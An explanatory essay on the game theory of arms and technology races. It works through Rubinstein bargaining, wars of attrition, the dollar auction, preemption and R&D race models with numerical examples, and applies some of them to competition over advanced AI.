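# Time pressure in arms races: when a side that wants to delay loses to one that escalates

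## What does it mean for time to favour one side of a race?

An arms race is a competition in which rival states build up their forces, each largely in response to the other. Britain and Germany raced to build battleships from the late 1890s until 1914, the United States and the Soviet Union raced to build nuclear weapons during the Cold War, and many analysts now use the term for the contest to build advanced artificial intelligence. The mathematical study of arms races began with Lewis Richardson, who in 1919 described two countries' arsenals with two differential equations. Each country's rate of building depended on the threat it saw in the other's weapons and on its own population's resistance to the expense. The political scientist James Fearon points out in *Arming and Arms Races* (2011) that Richardson's states react automatically. Because they make no decisions, the model can't show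 how time pressure would affect their choices.

Time favours one side of a race when each month that passes improves its prospects relative to its rival's. That side gains by drawing the contest out, and the other side must act soon or settle for less later. Whether a side that wants delay will lose to one willing to escalate depends on what the first side is delaying and how the second escalates, because "delay" and "escalate" can each mean two quite different things.

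### Two kinds of delay, two kinds of escalation

A side can delay by building a technology more slowly than it could, which we call slowing. The American opponents of a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb wanted to do this. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis recounts that they thought the country's margin of safety was large enough to survive a Soviet lead, while the programme's advocates expected catastrophe if the Soviets got the bomb first.

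A side can also postpone a confrontation with its rival while development continues. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait until an aggressor's intentions were clear, because its geography still left it time to stop the aggressor. Austria could not wait that long because it had strong powers on every side.

Escalation can likewise mean two things. A rival may build up arms faster, or it may increase coercion through threats, mobilisation or attack. Fearon's model treats these as separate choices. In every period, each state first chooses whether to build a unit of arms and then, having seen what the other built, chooses whether to attack. Between two equal states, the first kind of escalation can prevent the second, because both build at full speed until neither could win by getting one unit ahead, and then both stop. Many real build-ups have also ended without a fight. *Arms Races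 and Cooperation* (Downs, Rocke and Siverson 1985) draws its examples from nineteenth- and twentieth-century races that did not result in war.

So "delay loses to escalation" is four claims, and evidence for one does little to support another. For example, slowing may lose to a faster build-up even if putting off a confrontation doesn't lose to an attack.

### Some terms from game theory

A game, in the technical sense, is any situation in which what each participant gets depends on the others' choices as well as its own. A strategy is a player's plan for what to do in every possible situation, and a payoff is a number that represents how much the player values an outcome. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone.

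Game theorists often analyse sequential moves by backward induction, which *Game Theory* (Turocy and von Stengel, 2003) defines as finding the best choice at the last move, taking that choice as given, and then working towards the start. Suppose two states know that they will choose between restraint and arming exactly ten times, and that arming is always the better choice in a single round. Both arm in round ten because there is no later round to influence. Restraint in round nine therefore gains nothing, so both arm then too, and the same reasoning applies back to round one. People do not reliably behave like this. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times, and the pair did not settle into constant defection, the equivalent of arming. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*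 (1997) records John Nash's comment that human players cannot reason backwards through a hundred moves.

Discounting compares gains at different dates. A discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that gives today's value of a gain one period later. At a yearly factor of 0.9, a gain of 100 is worth 90 now if it comes next year and 81 if it comes in two years. Differences between discount factors compound over time, so an income of 1 per period for ever is worth 10 to a player with a factor of 0.9 and only 2 to a player with a factor of 0.5. A patient state, meaning one with a high discount factor, will therefore give up more today for security later.

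A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If a breakthrough has a constant hazard rate of 10 per cent a year, the average wait for it is ten years, and after five years without success the expected wait is still ten years. Nash noticed that a fixed chance that a game will end after each round affects players' choices exactly as a fixed discount rate does. A government that sees a one-in-ten chance each year that the race will be over has reason to give next year's rewards a tenth less weight.

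### Why the prisoner's dilemma has no clock

The usual model of an arms race is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects are held separately. Whatever the other does, each does better by confessing, yet both end up worse off than if both had kept silent. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) is a recent version about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. It models two countries that choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects safety. The winner receives A and the loser B. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates wins with probability x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents the danger from a riskier AGI.

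For example, if A is 10, B is 2, x is one quarter and c is 1, the expected payoffs are as follows, with Country 1's first in each cell.

| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: faster |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1: baseline** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **Country 1: faster** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

If Country 2 holds back, Country 1 gets 7 by accelerating and 6 by holding back. If Country 2 accelerates, Country 1 gets 5 by accelerating and 3 by holding back. Country 2 faces the same payoffs, so both accelerate and get 5 each, although both would get 6 if they held back. In general, the dilemma holds as long as (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and here the two values are 2 and 1. If the shared danger c rises from 1 to 3, a lone accelerator gets only 5, less than the 6 from joint restraint. Joint restraint then becomes an equilibrium, though joint acceleration remains one too. The obstacle is then trust, because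 neither country wants to race but each will if it expects the other to.

The table does not represent time pressure. The countries move once and at the same time, so neither can wait to see what the other does, and a country that chooses "faster" cannot change its choice later. The payoffs are also symmetric, so neither country can be in more of a hurry than the other. Unequal payoffs would not help much, because the table would still have no dates, no record of who is ahead and no option to attack.

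Repeating the game solves only part of this problem. If the number of rounds is unlimited or unknown, patient players can sustain restraint by threatening to punish cheating later. But a standard repeated game has the same payoffs every round, whatever the players did before. Fearon objects that real arms accumulate and that a state can at some point use them, so today's choices change the position from which both sides choose tomorrow. Abraham and colleagues add that AGI arrives only once and ends the game, so a punishment planned for afterwards may never come.

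Time pressure appears as soon as arms accumulate. Suppose that in Fearon's model an attacker wins if it has at least one and a half times the defender's arms, and that one state has 5 units and the other 4. The leader cannot win yet, but it could if it added one unit and the follower added none, which would make it 6 to 4. The follower is under pressure to build this period, and the leader is not. But the leader has no reason to build if it is sure the follower will, and the follower has no reason to build if it is sure the leader will not, so in equilibrium both choose partly at random. If they are patient, or arms are cheap, the follower almost certainly builds and the leader almost certainly does not.

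The other standard baseline is the security dilemma, which explains why states that want nothing from each other may race anyway. Jervis defines it as the problem that many of the ways a state makes itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but whatever Britain intended, the same navy could seize German colonies and trade. The dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. It eases when a state can survive being cheated. Jervis argues that such a state no longer has to choose at the same moment as its rival, and can wait for the rival to move before responding. A state without that margin of safety must treat the first ambiguous sign of menace as a real threat.

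### Who has to hurry

Four quantities determine whether time favours one side. The most obvious is the trend in relative strength, which matters even between states that are currently content with each other, because leaders cannot bind their successors. A declining state has to consider what a stronger neighbour will want in ten years. Preventive action, an attack made now for fear of being weaker later, stems from this concern. Even Bismarck, who once likened preventive war to suicide from fear of death, held that no government that thought war inevitable would let the enemy choose when it began.

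Each further period also has a cost, which the two sides rarely bear equally. In a war of attrition, where both sides pay to stay in and the one that stays longer takes the prize, this cost almost entirely determines which side time favours. It matters in arms races too. Fearon finds that two equal states may fight at the very start if they would rather take an even chance of winning a war than pay to build up to a stable balance. The cost can also be negative, as when a country earns good returns from today's AI while it develops more advanced systems.

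A race may also have a deadline, a date after which some action stops working. In the example of the two states with 5 units and 4, if the leader has reached 8 while the other still has 4, the follower's next unit only makes it 8 to 5, and the leader still has more than the one and a half times it needs. The follower has then missed its deadline for saving itself, and in Fearon's equilibrium neither state builds at that point and the leader attacks. A leader's rivals may face another kind of deadline, the point of no return, after which they can no longer stop its programme without unacceptable losses.

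The last factor is the advantage of moving first, either by finishing a technology or by striking. A government will hurry if it believes this advantage exists, even if it doesn't. In 1914, on Jervis's account, both sides believed that the army to move first could drive deep enough to wreck the other's mobilisation. No one expected such an advantage at sea, because submarines, mines and coastal fortifications protected the fleets at home. The armies therefore rushed to attack, while the navies prepared to defend themselves. Trenches and machine guns in fact gave the defender an overwhelming advantage on land, but the armies had already attacked by the time this became clear.

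These quantities interact, and Abraham and colleagues give a formula that shows how, for the case in which each country fixes its pace until AGI arrives. Let h be the hazard rate, the chance that AGI arrives in any one round. Let C be what a country earns in a round without AGI when both keep to the baseline, and F what it would earn in that round by accelerating alone. Joint restraint is an equilibrium if

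h / (1 − h) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

With the numbers from the table, the square bracket equals 1. At a hazard rate of 10 per cent, restraint holds if its payoff per round exceeds that of breaking ranks by just over 0.11. The required difference rises to 1 at a hazard rate of 50 per cent and to 4 at 80 per cent. The sooner the race is expected to end, the greater the per-round advantage of restraint must be. If the danger c is large enough to make the bracket negative, the effect reverses, and an imminent finish strengthens the case for restraint. The formula still treats the two countries as identical and the hazard rate as constant, so it cannot represent a trend in relative strength.

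The four quantities combine differently in different contests, and the side under pressure changes with them.

| Situation | Who must hurry | What delay costs |
|---|---|---|
| Endurance contest | The side that pays more per period or has less patience | The running cost of staying in |
| Race to be first | Both, and above all a side that expects its rival to move next | The prize, if the rival moves first |
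| Shifting power | The side in relative decline | Bargaining strength, and the chance of winning a later fight |
| Race with a shared danger | Both, if the prize outweighs the danger or each expects the other to race; otherwise neither | Some chance of arriving first, in exchange for a lower risk to everyone if the rival holds back too |

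## Why does the side that can hold out longer usually win?

A side that can wait doesn't have to accept a bad offer. This gives it an advantage over a rival in a hurry even if neither attacks, and game theorists can calculate how large the advantage is.

### Bargaining with a rival in a hurry

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) considers two players who must agree on how to divide a pie. Between rival states, the pie might be a disputed territory or the number of missiles a treaty allows. As *Binding Agreements I* (Ray, 2006) describes the game, the players take turns proposing a division, and the game ends when one accepts the other's proposal. A player who refuses makes the next proposal one round later, and there is no limit on the number of rounds.

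Suppose that player 1 has a discount factor of d1 and player 2 a discount factor of d2. Let x be the share that player 1 keeps when it proposes, and y the share that player 2 keeps when it proposes. Player 2 can always refuse and keep y in the next round, which is worth d2·y to it now. Player 1 therefore has to offer that much, and has no reason to offer more, so x = 1 − d2·y. By the same reasoning y = 1 − d1·x, and combining the two equations gives

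x = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1·d2).

Suppose a patient player has a discount factor of 0.95 and an impatient one has 0.80. If the patient player proposes first, it keeps 0.20/0.24, or about 83 per cent of the pie. If the impatient player proposes first, it keeps 0.05/0.24, or about 21 per cent, which leaves 79 per cent for its rival. Going first adds only four percentage points to the patient player's share, while being more patient adds about thirty. The two settle in the first round, so the patient player never has to wait for its larger share.

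In another version of the game, each player loses a fixed amount every round instead of discounting. Rubinstein found that player 1 gets the whole pie if it loses less per round than its rival, but if it loses more, it gets only a slice equal to what its rival loses in one round. The size of the difference doesn't affect who wins, so a player that loses 1.0 per cent of the pie per round gets all or nearly all of it against one that loses 1.1 per cent. Real negotiations are rarely so lopsided, and laboratory experiments have given the predicted divisions only limited support.

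A deadline can overturn the patient player's advantage. Suppose the pie disappears unless the players agree within two rounds, and the impatient player makes the last offer. In the last round the patient player would accept almost nothing rather than lose everything, so the impatient player can keep nearly the whole pie. One round earlier, the impatient player values that outcome at 80 per cent of the pie. The patient player must therefore offer 80 per cent at the start and keeps 20, about a quarter of what it would get without the deadline. With ten rounds its share recovers to 62 per cent, and with twenty to 78. If instead there are three rounds and the patient player makes both the first and last offers, it gets 96 per cent. A side in a hurry should therefore want a close deadline and the last offer before it.

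### When the rivals cannot split the prize

When there is nothing to divide, or neither side trusts the other to keep to a division, the contest becomes a war of attrition, which lasts until one side gives up. The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced this model in 1974 to explain how animals behave in conflicts. *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* (Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson, 1988) works out its equilibria in the general case. Each player chooses a time at which it will concede if its rival hasn't already. Conceding later is worse than conceding sooner, but at every moment each player would do better if the other conceded first. Staying in may mean spending money or, as in brinkmanship, facing a growing risk of war. AI firms that each want the other to stop first are in a related position.

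In this game, a state holds out by continuing to spend on its build-up. A state that postpones a showdown while it keeps building up is holding out, but one that slows its build-up because it finds the expense too great is closer to conceding. The advantage of holding out longer therefore applies only to the first kind of delay.

Suppose two states each value a prize at 100. Staying in costs the high-cost side 10 a month and the low-cost side 2. In one equilibrium, each side quits at a random time. Levin (2004), in *Wars of Attrition*, derives the quitting rates from the condition that each side must be indifferent between quitting now and staying a moment longer, since a side that preferred one option would not choose at random.

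The high-cost side will pay 10 for another month only if it has at least a 10 per cent chance of winning the 100 during that month. The low-cost side must therefore quit at a hazard rate of 10 per cent a month. The low-cost side needs only a 2 per cent chance to justify its cost of 2, so the high-cost side quits at 2 per cent a month. In general, each side quits at a rate equal to the other side's monthly cost divided by how much the other side values the prize.

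So the side with the lower costs quits five times as fast, and the side with the higher costs wins five times in six. The contest lasts a little over eight months on average, and the two sides together spend an expected 100, the full value of the prize. Levin calls a similar result odd, and Myatt (2005), in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, calls this kind of equilibrium "quirky". It arises because a side that is indifferent between quitting and staying is willing to quit at any rate. In equilibrium, that rate must keep its rival indifferent too, so it depends on the rival's costs rather than its own. The higher the rival's costs, the faster the side must quit to make staying worthwhile for the rival.

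There are also equilibria in which one side quits at once because it expects the other never to quit. If the contest has no end date, either side can be the one that quits, even the low-cost side. Because it quits, nobody tests its belief that the rival would stay. The basic model therefore gives little support to the idea that the side with more endurance wins.

Hendricks and colleagues found that the equilibrium with random quitting usually disappears if the contest has a final date and the two sides differ. Suppose that a coin toss will award the prize after 36 months if neither side has quit. The coin toss is worth 50 to each side, so each would rather wait for it than quit once its remaining costs fall below 50. The low-cost side reaches this point in month 11, with 25 months to go, and the high-cost side only in month 31. From month 11, the high-cost side therefore faces a rival that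 will not quit, and waiting for the coin toss would cost it 250, so it should give up. The low-cost side can foresee this, so it won't quit shortly before month 11 either, which leaves the high-cost side no reason to stay until then. The same reasoning applies to every earlier month, so the high-cost side quits at the start.

But if the coin toss is less than five months away when the contest begins, the high-cost side does better to wait for it than to quit, so both sides stay to the end. As in bargaining, a close deadline helps the side that would lose a long contest.

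A budget limit that everyone knows about has a similar effect. Levin points out that a player certain to run out of resources on a particular date would lose if it stayed until then, so it should quit immediately. Real contestants are seldom this certain. McAfee's *Continuing Wars of Attrition* describes the American Civil War, in which the Union expected the Confederacy to stop fighting when it ran out of materials, and the Confederacy expected the Union's losses to become politically unsustainable. The Union paid more for a long war but had a much larger budget, while the Confederacy had few resources and believed it was fighting for its existence. Each side had some reason to think it would last longer, and the war went on for four years.

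### How a few stubborn players change the result

Most people expect the side with higher costs to give way. Game theorists usually get this result by adding a small chance that a player will never quit. Such a player can be rational. A government may be sure to fall if it backs down, and a firm that makes a profit even while it competes has no reason to leave the market. Kornhauser, Rubinstein and Wilson (1986), in *Reputation and Patience in the "War of Attrition"*, showed that this addition can leave a single equilibrium, in which the weaker player, such as the more impatient one, concedes immediately.

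Suppose, in Levin's version, that the states with monthly costs of 10 and 2 each have a 1 per cent chance of being stubborn. The longer a side stays in, the more likely it is to be stubborn, because ordinary players keep dropping out. The low-cost side's reputation grows faster, since an ordinary player in its position quits at a higher rate. After about 46 months, any ordinary player in that position would have quit, so if the low-cost side was still in, its rival could be certain that it was stubborn. The high-cost side, with a quitting rate of 2 per cent a month, would need about 230 months to build the same reputation.

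The two reputations have to become certain at the same moment. Otherwise an ordinary player would find itself facing a rival that it knew would never quit, and would leave at once. Its rival, seeing this coming, would stop quitting beforehand, and the calculation that kept both sides in would fail. The high-cost side can make up the difference only at the very start, by quitting so often that its mere presence afterwards is impressive. If zH and zL are the chances that the high-cost and low-cost sides are stubborn, it quits at once with probability

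1 − zH / zL^0.2,

where 0.2 is the ratio of the low cost to the high one. With 1 per cent for both, this is 97.5 per cent. If the high-cost side does stay, its rival raises its estimate that it is stubborn from 1 per cent to about 40.

*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) adds stubborn players to the bargaining game. Each player opens with a demand, and there is some chance that the player is stubborn and will never accept less. An ordinary player can make the same demand and hope that its rival gives way. If the players can make offers often enough, the bargaining turns into a war of attrition, because an ordinary player that softens its demand reveals that it isn't stubborn and then concedes almost immediately. A player is stronger if its rival is more impatient or if it is itself more likely to be stubborn. It is weaker if it demands more, because a rival that would get little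 by conceding loses little by waiting.

Abreu and Gul find that the delay disappears as the chance of stubbornness shrinks towards zero, provided that stubborn players might make a wide range of demands. Each player's share then becomes inversely proportional to its rate of impatience. For the discount factors of 0.95 and 0.80, the patient player gets about 81 per cent, between the 79 and 83 per cent that Rubinstein's formula gives. The two models start from very different assumptions, so it is somewhat reassuring that they produce almost the same division.

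In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) ran Abreu and Gul's game in a laboratory with some stubborn players built in, and the human subjects imitated them. This supports the mechanism, but we can't use it to estimate how likely a particular government is to be stubborn.

### How much depends on the stubborn player

Even a tiny chance that a side is stubborn can decide the contest, so the result depends heavily on the chances assumed. Suppose the low-cost side still has a 1 per cent chance of being stubborn but the high-cost side has a 50 per cent chance, perhaps because its leaders have staked their careers on winning. In Levin's model, the low-cost side now quits at once with a probability of 68 per cent. Once the high-cost side's chance of being stubborn passes about 40 per cent, it outweighs the other side's fivefold cost advantage.

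The result also depends partly on how the analyst assumes stubborn players behave. In Levin's version, a stubborn player never quits. Kornhauser and colleagues allow other kinds of irrational behaviour, but their method yields a single equilibrium for only some of them.

Other changes to the game can also remove the odd equilibrium. Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon (2019), in *The Absence of Attrition in the War of Attrition under Complete Information*, found that players don't quit at random in equilibrium if the costs of the contest fluctuate unpredictably and the two sides would get different payoffs by leaving. Myatt's 2005 paper tried three changes to the basic game. In one, a player that wants to quit may be unable to. In another, the winner sometimes bears the costs of staying as long as it had planned, even if its rival left earlier. The third imposes a time limit, after which chance decides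 the winner. If any of these changes is small enough, the weaker side almost always leaves at once. If the change is larger, the weaker side leaves quickly but not instantly, and two nearly equal sides may still fight for some time.

But the "weaker" side here is the one that looks weaker. In Myatt's game, each player knows how much it values the prize but has only a rough idea of how much its rival values it. The player that seems likely to value the prize less gives up, even if it values it more. Players' real strengths then don't affect the outcome, so a player may gain more by appearing determined than by becoming stronger.

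Myatt (2025), in *The impact of perceived strength in the war of attrition*, adds that greater uncertainty about a player tends to make it stronger. A player is stronger when its rival finds it more plausible that the player values the prize extremely highly, and a rival that knows little about the player can't rule this out. A secretive state may therefore outlast an open one with the same resources.

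### How sunk costs keep both sides in

In the example with costs of 10 and 2, the high-cost side may still be in the contest after 20 months, having spent 200 on a prize worth 100. This isn't necessarily a mistake. It can't recover the 200, and its decision in month 21 is the same as in month 1, because another month still costs 10 and brings a 10 per cent chance of winning 100.

*The Dollar Auction game* (Shubik, 1971) turned this into a party game. An auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder, but the runner-up also has to pay what they bid. *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (Conversable Economist blog, 2011) describes what happens when one player has bid 95 cents and the other a dollar. If the first player quits, they lose 95 cents. If they bid $1.05 and win, they lose only 5 cents. So they bid, and their rival faces the same choice. Shubik advised holding the auction when "spirits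 are high", because people tend not to start calculating until there have been at least two bids. By then two players stand to lose money if they quit, and the dollar often sells for considerably more than a dollar.

O'Neill (1986), in *International Escalation and the Dollar Auction*, worked out how two rational players would bid if each knew the other's budget. Both have $2.50, they bid in multiples of 5 cents, and they don't bid if they would do equally well by staying out. A rational player will add up to 95 cents to its bid to be sure of winning the dollar. A player that has bid $1.55 would therefore be willing to go to $2.50, which nobody can beat. A bid of $1.55 therefore wins against a rival that has bid less, so a player that has bid 60 cents would be willing to raise its bid to $1.55. The opening bidder should thus bid 60 cents, and the other should stay out. If the other bid 65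 cents instead, the opener would jump to $1.55, and the other would have to add $1.85 to win a dollar.

The opening bid in this solution changes sharply with small changes in the budget. If both players have $1.95, the same reasoning gives an opening bid of 5 cents, and if they have $1.90 it gives 95 cents. Governments do not know each other's budgets that precisely. Leininger (1989) confirmed O'Neill's conclusion that rational players should not bid against each other in this version of the auction, but found that they may do so in a more general one. Ødegaard and Zheng (2017), in *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction*, found that without the budget limit there are equilibria in which two bidders escalate until they have, on average, used up everything they could have gained. Rational bidders may overpay in a particular auction, but the seller's expected revenue never exceeds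 the value of the prize. A dollar that regularly sells for more than a dollar is therefore a sign that the bidders did not think ahead before they joined.

O'Neill's players also have equal budgets and value the dollar equally, so neither can hold out longer. The player that bids first wins by bidding enough that its rival never enters.

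## When does waiting lose to moving first?

In a preemption game, whoever acts first takes most of the reward. Acting may mean launching a product, adopting a technology or starting a weapons programme. Both sides may wish they could act later, when the technology is cheaper or works better, but neither wants to come second. In a war of attrition, by contrast, acting means giving up, so each side wants its rival to act first. Preemption here does not involve an attack; delay means starting late or slowing down, and escalation means setting a faster pace.

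### How the fear of coming second brings the date forward

Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, analysed firms that each choose when to adopt a new technology. An early adopter takes profit from its rival. But a firm that waits may pay less to buy the technology and adapt to it, as Jennifer Reinganum noted in *On the diffusion of new technology* (1981).

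For example, suppose moving first at date t is worth 10t − t², and moving second is worth 9 no matter when the first side moves.

| Date of the first move | Value of moving first | Value of moving second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 16 | 9 |
| 3 | 21 | 9 |
| 4 | 24 | 9 |
| 5 | 25 | 9 |

A side without a rival would wait until date 5 and earn 25. With a rival, this plan fails because the rival can move just before date 5, earn almost 25 and leave the other side with 9. Each side therefore wants to move slightly earlier than the other plans to. This undercutting stops at date 1, when moving first and moving second are both worth 9. Neither side wants to move before then, since moving first at date 0.5 would earn 4.75 and leave the rival with 9. In equilibrium, one side moves at date 1, the other moves later, and each earns 9.

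This is the "rent equalization" in the title of Fudenberg and Tirole's paper. The threat of preemption leaves two firms equally well off, though this need not hold with three or more. So the side that waits does no worse here than the side that moves first, but both do worse than they could have. If they could bind themselves to toss a coin at date 5 for the right to move, each would expect to earn 17.

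The two sides may earn different amounts by moving second. If one would earn 16, it has no reason to move first before date 2. Its rival, which would still earn only 9, can then wait until just before date 2 and earn almost 16. The side that would earn less by moving second moves first, but how long it can wait depends on how much its rival would earn by moving second.

Fudenberg and Tirole found that the firms can also both wait and adopt together at a late date if preempting brings a small enough gain. For example, if adopting together late is worth 27 to each side and adopting first is worth at most 25, neither side preempts. If adopting together is worth only 20, a side would do better to adopt first at date 3, so each side again tries to move before the other.

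### Research races without memory

A firm can choose when to adopt an existing technology, but spending on research only improves its chance of making a discovery soon. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models a race in which each firm's initial investment gives it a constant hazard rate of success, and the first firm to succeed takes the prize. A firm's chance of winning is its hazard rate divided by the sum of all firms' rates.

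If two firms each have a discovery rate of 10 per cent a year, each wins half the time, and the first discovery takes five years on average. If one of them halves its rate, its chance of winning falls to 5/15, or one third, and the average wait rises to 6.7 years. If it slows by only a tenth, its chance falls from 50 per cent to about 47. The effect also depends on the number of rivals. Against three equal rivals, halving its rate lowers a firm's chance from one in four to one in seven. These figures assume that the discovery rate is proportional to effort. In Loury's model, returns to investment eventually diminish, and a firm past that point could halve its spending and lose less than half its rate.

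With a constant hazard rate, past work has no effect on the chance of success today, so a temporary slowdown does a firm little harm. A firm that runs at half its rate for one year and then returns to full speed still has a nearly 48 per cent chance of winning. The slowdown lowers its chance of success only during that year, and afterwards it is level with its rival again.

Loury found that each firm spends less when it has more rivals, but the first discovery still comes sooner because more firms are looking. The firms also spend more than would be best for them as a group, since each ignores how its own effort lowers the others' chances.

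In Lee and Wilde's later model, from 1980, firms pay continuously until one succeeds, rather than once at the outset as in Loury's (Reinganum 1989, *The Timing of Innovation Research Development and Diffusion*). *A Dynamic Game of R and D* (Reinganum 1982) also lets firms change their effort over time. Its firms will abandon the project if nobody has succeeded by a fixed date, and they work harder as that date approaches. If the winner takes everything, having more rivals makes each firm work harder, the opposite of Loury's result.

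### When a small lead settles the race

Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) point out in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that a contest in which nobody can get ahead is hardly a race. They studied what happens when experience raises a firm's success rate. In their first example, firms can't vary their pace, and the research would be profitable for one firm but not for two if both continued to the end. The research also loses money at first, while the success rate is low.

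If firm A starts a month before firm B, A will be the first to have enough experience that it would continue whatever B did. B would then expect to lose money by staying, so it would quit. B can foresee this, so it has no reason to pay for the months before then and drops out at once. A lead of a day would have the same effect. B might have made the discovery first by luck, and its chance might have been almost as good as A's. But B can't drive A out, because it could never have become more likely than A to win.

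A follower competes if it can leapfrog the leader, which Fudenberg and colleagues define as overtaking it in useful knowledge. This can happen when research has several stages. A firm that is behind in the first stage may get lucky, finish it first and start the second while its rival is still working on the first. The former leader may then quit.

Leapfrogging can also happen when each firm learns of its rival's change of pace only after a delay, called a detection lag. In a numerical version of the model, the prize is worth 100, and in each period a firm can take one step at a cost of 10 or two steps at a cost of 24. Each firm learns what its rival did only when the period ends. The leader has one step to go and the follower has two. If both finish in the same period, the firm that has gone further wins, and a coin toss settles a tie.

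If the leader were certain to take one step, the follower would take two and tie. If the leader were certain to take two, the follower would quit, and the leader would have wasted money on the extra step. In equilibrium, both therefore choose partly at random. The leader takes two steps 52 per cent of the time, and the follower does so 28 per cent of the time and otherwise quits. The follower wins the prize about 7 per cent of the time, which on average just covers the cost of its steps.

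A follower that is two or more steps behind quits immediately, and the leader then finishes at the cheaper, slower pace. The lead needed to make a follower quit depends on the detection lag. Halving the lag halves the distance from which a follower will still try to catch up, and as the lag approaches zero, any lead becomes large enough.

Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the winner depends on how far each player is from the finish, how much it values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it makes progress. A player that starts behind may therefore win if it is strong enough in the other respects. In their model, the winner often behaves exactly as it would without a rival, and competition affects its behaviour only in the first stage, if at all.

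### When followers catch up

Followers are slower to give up when luck affects the speed of each stage, but theorists disagree about how hard they try. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found that the leader works harder than the follower and that effort rises as the gap closes. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, reached a similar result for a two-stage race. On this view, a lead tends to grow, and a side that slows enough to be caught will face an opponent that is trying harder.

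Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, objects that followers in real races often speed up. In 1998 the company Celera Genomics set out to sequence the human genome before the publicly funded Human Genome Project. The project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 and greatly increased its pace. Celera started as the underdog, but on Doraszelski's account it still won, completing a draft in 2000. He also cites four empirical studies that found followers catching up in at least some cases.

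In his model, a firm's success rate depends on both its current work and its accumulated knowledge. Suppose a leader's knowledge gives it a success rate of 6 per cent a year and a follower's gives it 2, while current work adds 4 percentage points to each. The leader would then win 62.5 per cent of the time. If it halved its current work, it would still win 57 per cent of the time. If neither firm had any accumulated knowledge, a firm that halved its work would reduce its chance of winning from 50 per cent to 33. These figures understate the effect of a long slowdown, because a firm that does less work also adds less to its knowledge.

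Doraszelski finds that the leader tends to ease off because its existing knowledge keeps helping it, and that the follower eventually works harder than the leader. Early in the race, though, the follower may work less than the leader if each addition to knowledge is worth more than the last. Whether a leader can slow safely therefore depends on the technology. It has some room to slow if old knowledge continues to produce discoveries, but if success depends on finishing the next stage, one lucky result by the follower may be enough to overtake it.

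### What uncertainty adds to the value of waiting

So far, both sides have known the size of the prize. When they don't, a side that waits can learn whether the prize is worth having before it spends money it can't get back. Economists call this benefit the option value of waiting, after the financial option, which gives its holder the right to buy something later at a price fixed today.

Suppose a programme costs 100 and secures a prize that will turn out next year to be worth either 150 or 70, with equal probability. Investing now has an expected profit of 10. A firm that waits will invest only if the prize is worth 150, so its expected profit is 25, or 22.5 today at a discount factor of 0.9. Waiting is therefore better unless the chance that a rival takes the prize first exceeds about 56 per cent. Greater uncertainty about the prize's value raises this threshold. If the prize will be worth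 either 200 or 20, which has the same average, the threshold is about 78 per cent.

Weeds (2000), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, combines this kind of uncertainty with a memoryless research race. The value of the prize fluctuates continuously, and a firm that invests gains a constant chance of making the discovery. If the prize has no upward or downward trend, a lone firm should wait until the expected value of its project reaches b/(b − 1) times the cost, where

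b = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²).

Here r is the interest rate and σ is the volatility of the prize, the typical size of its yearly swings. With r at 5 per cent and σ at 20 per cent, the project must be worth 1.86 times its cost before the firm invests. Once a rival has invested, the firm must add the rival's hazard rate to r, because each year of waiting now risks losing the prize. At a hazard rate of 10 per cent, the required ratio drops to 1.44. Doubling the volatility to 40 per cent raises the ratio to 3.30 without an active rival and 2.04 with one, so waiting still has some value even when a rival is active.

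When neither firm has invested yet, the outcome may resemble the preemption game, in which one firm invests early, at the point where leading and following are worth the same, and both do worse than if they had cooperated. As the hazard rate becomes very large, the first firm invests as soon as it can break even, and its option to wait is worth nothing.

But rivalry can also lengthen the wait. A firm that invests first starts the race and gives its rival a reason to follow sooner. If that reaction would hurt the first firm enough, both firms wait longer than a lone firm would and then invest together. In Weeds's numerical results, joint waiting becomes more likely when volatility or the interest rate is high, or when each firm's chance of a quick discovery is low. In *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments*, a study of two firms in a growing market, joint adoption is the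 only equilibrium if demand is volatile enough.

In Weeds's model, joint waiting still requires some trust, because early investment remains an equilibrium even when both firms would do better to wait. A firm that expects its rival to move early will try to invest first. Trust also matters in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), where research may bring disaster on both firms and each may want to stop only if the other does.

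### When it pays to be second

The pressure to move first comes from the gap in value between moving first and moving second, so anything that makes moving second better delays the first move. In the preemption game, raising the value of moving second from 9 to 16 for both sides delays the first move from date 1 to date 2. Raising it to 21 delays the move to date 3, and 24 to date 4. Above 25, neither side wants to move first at any date, and the contest becomes a war of attrition.

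The same gap between first and second place determines how much a firm loses by slowing down in a memoryless race. If first place is worth 100 and second place nothing, a firm that halves its success rate against an equal rival loses about 17 in expected winnings. If second place is worth 60, it loses less than 7. A side that wants more time therefore has a reason to improve second place for its rival as well as for itself, since a rival that loses less by finishing second has less reason to hurry.

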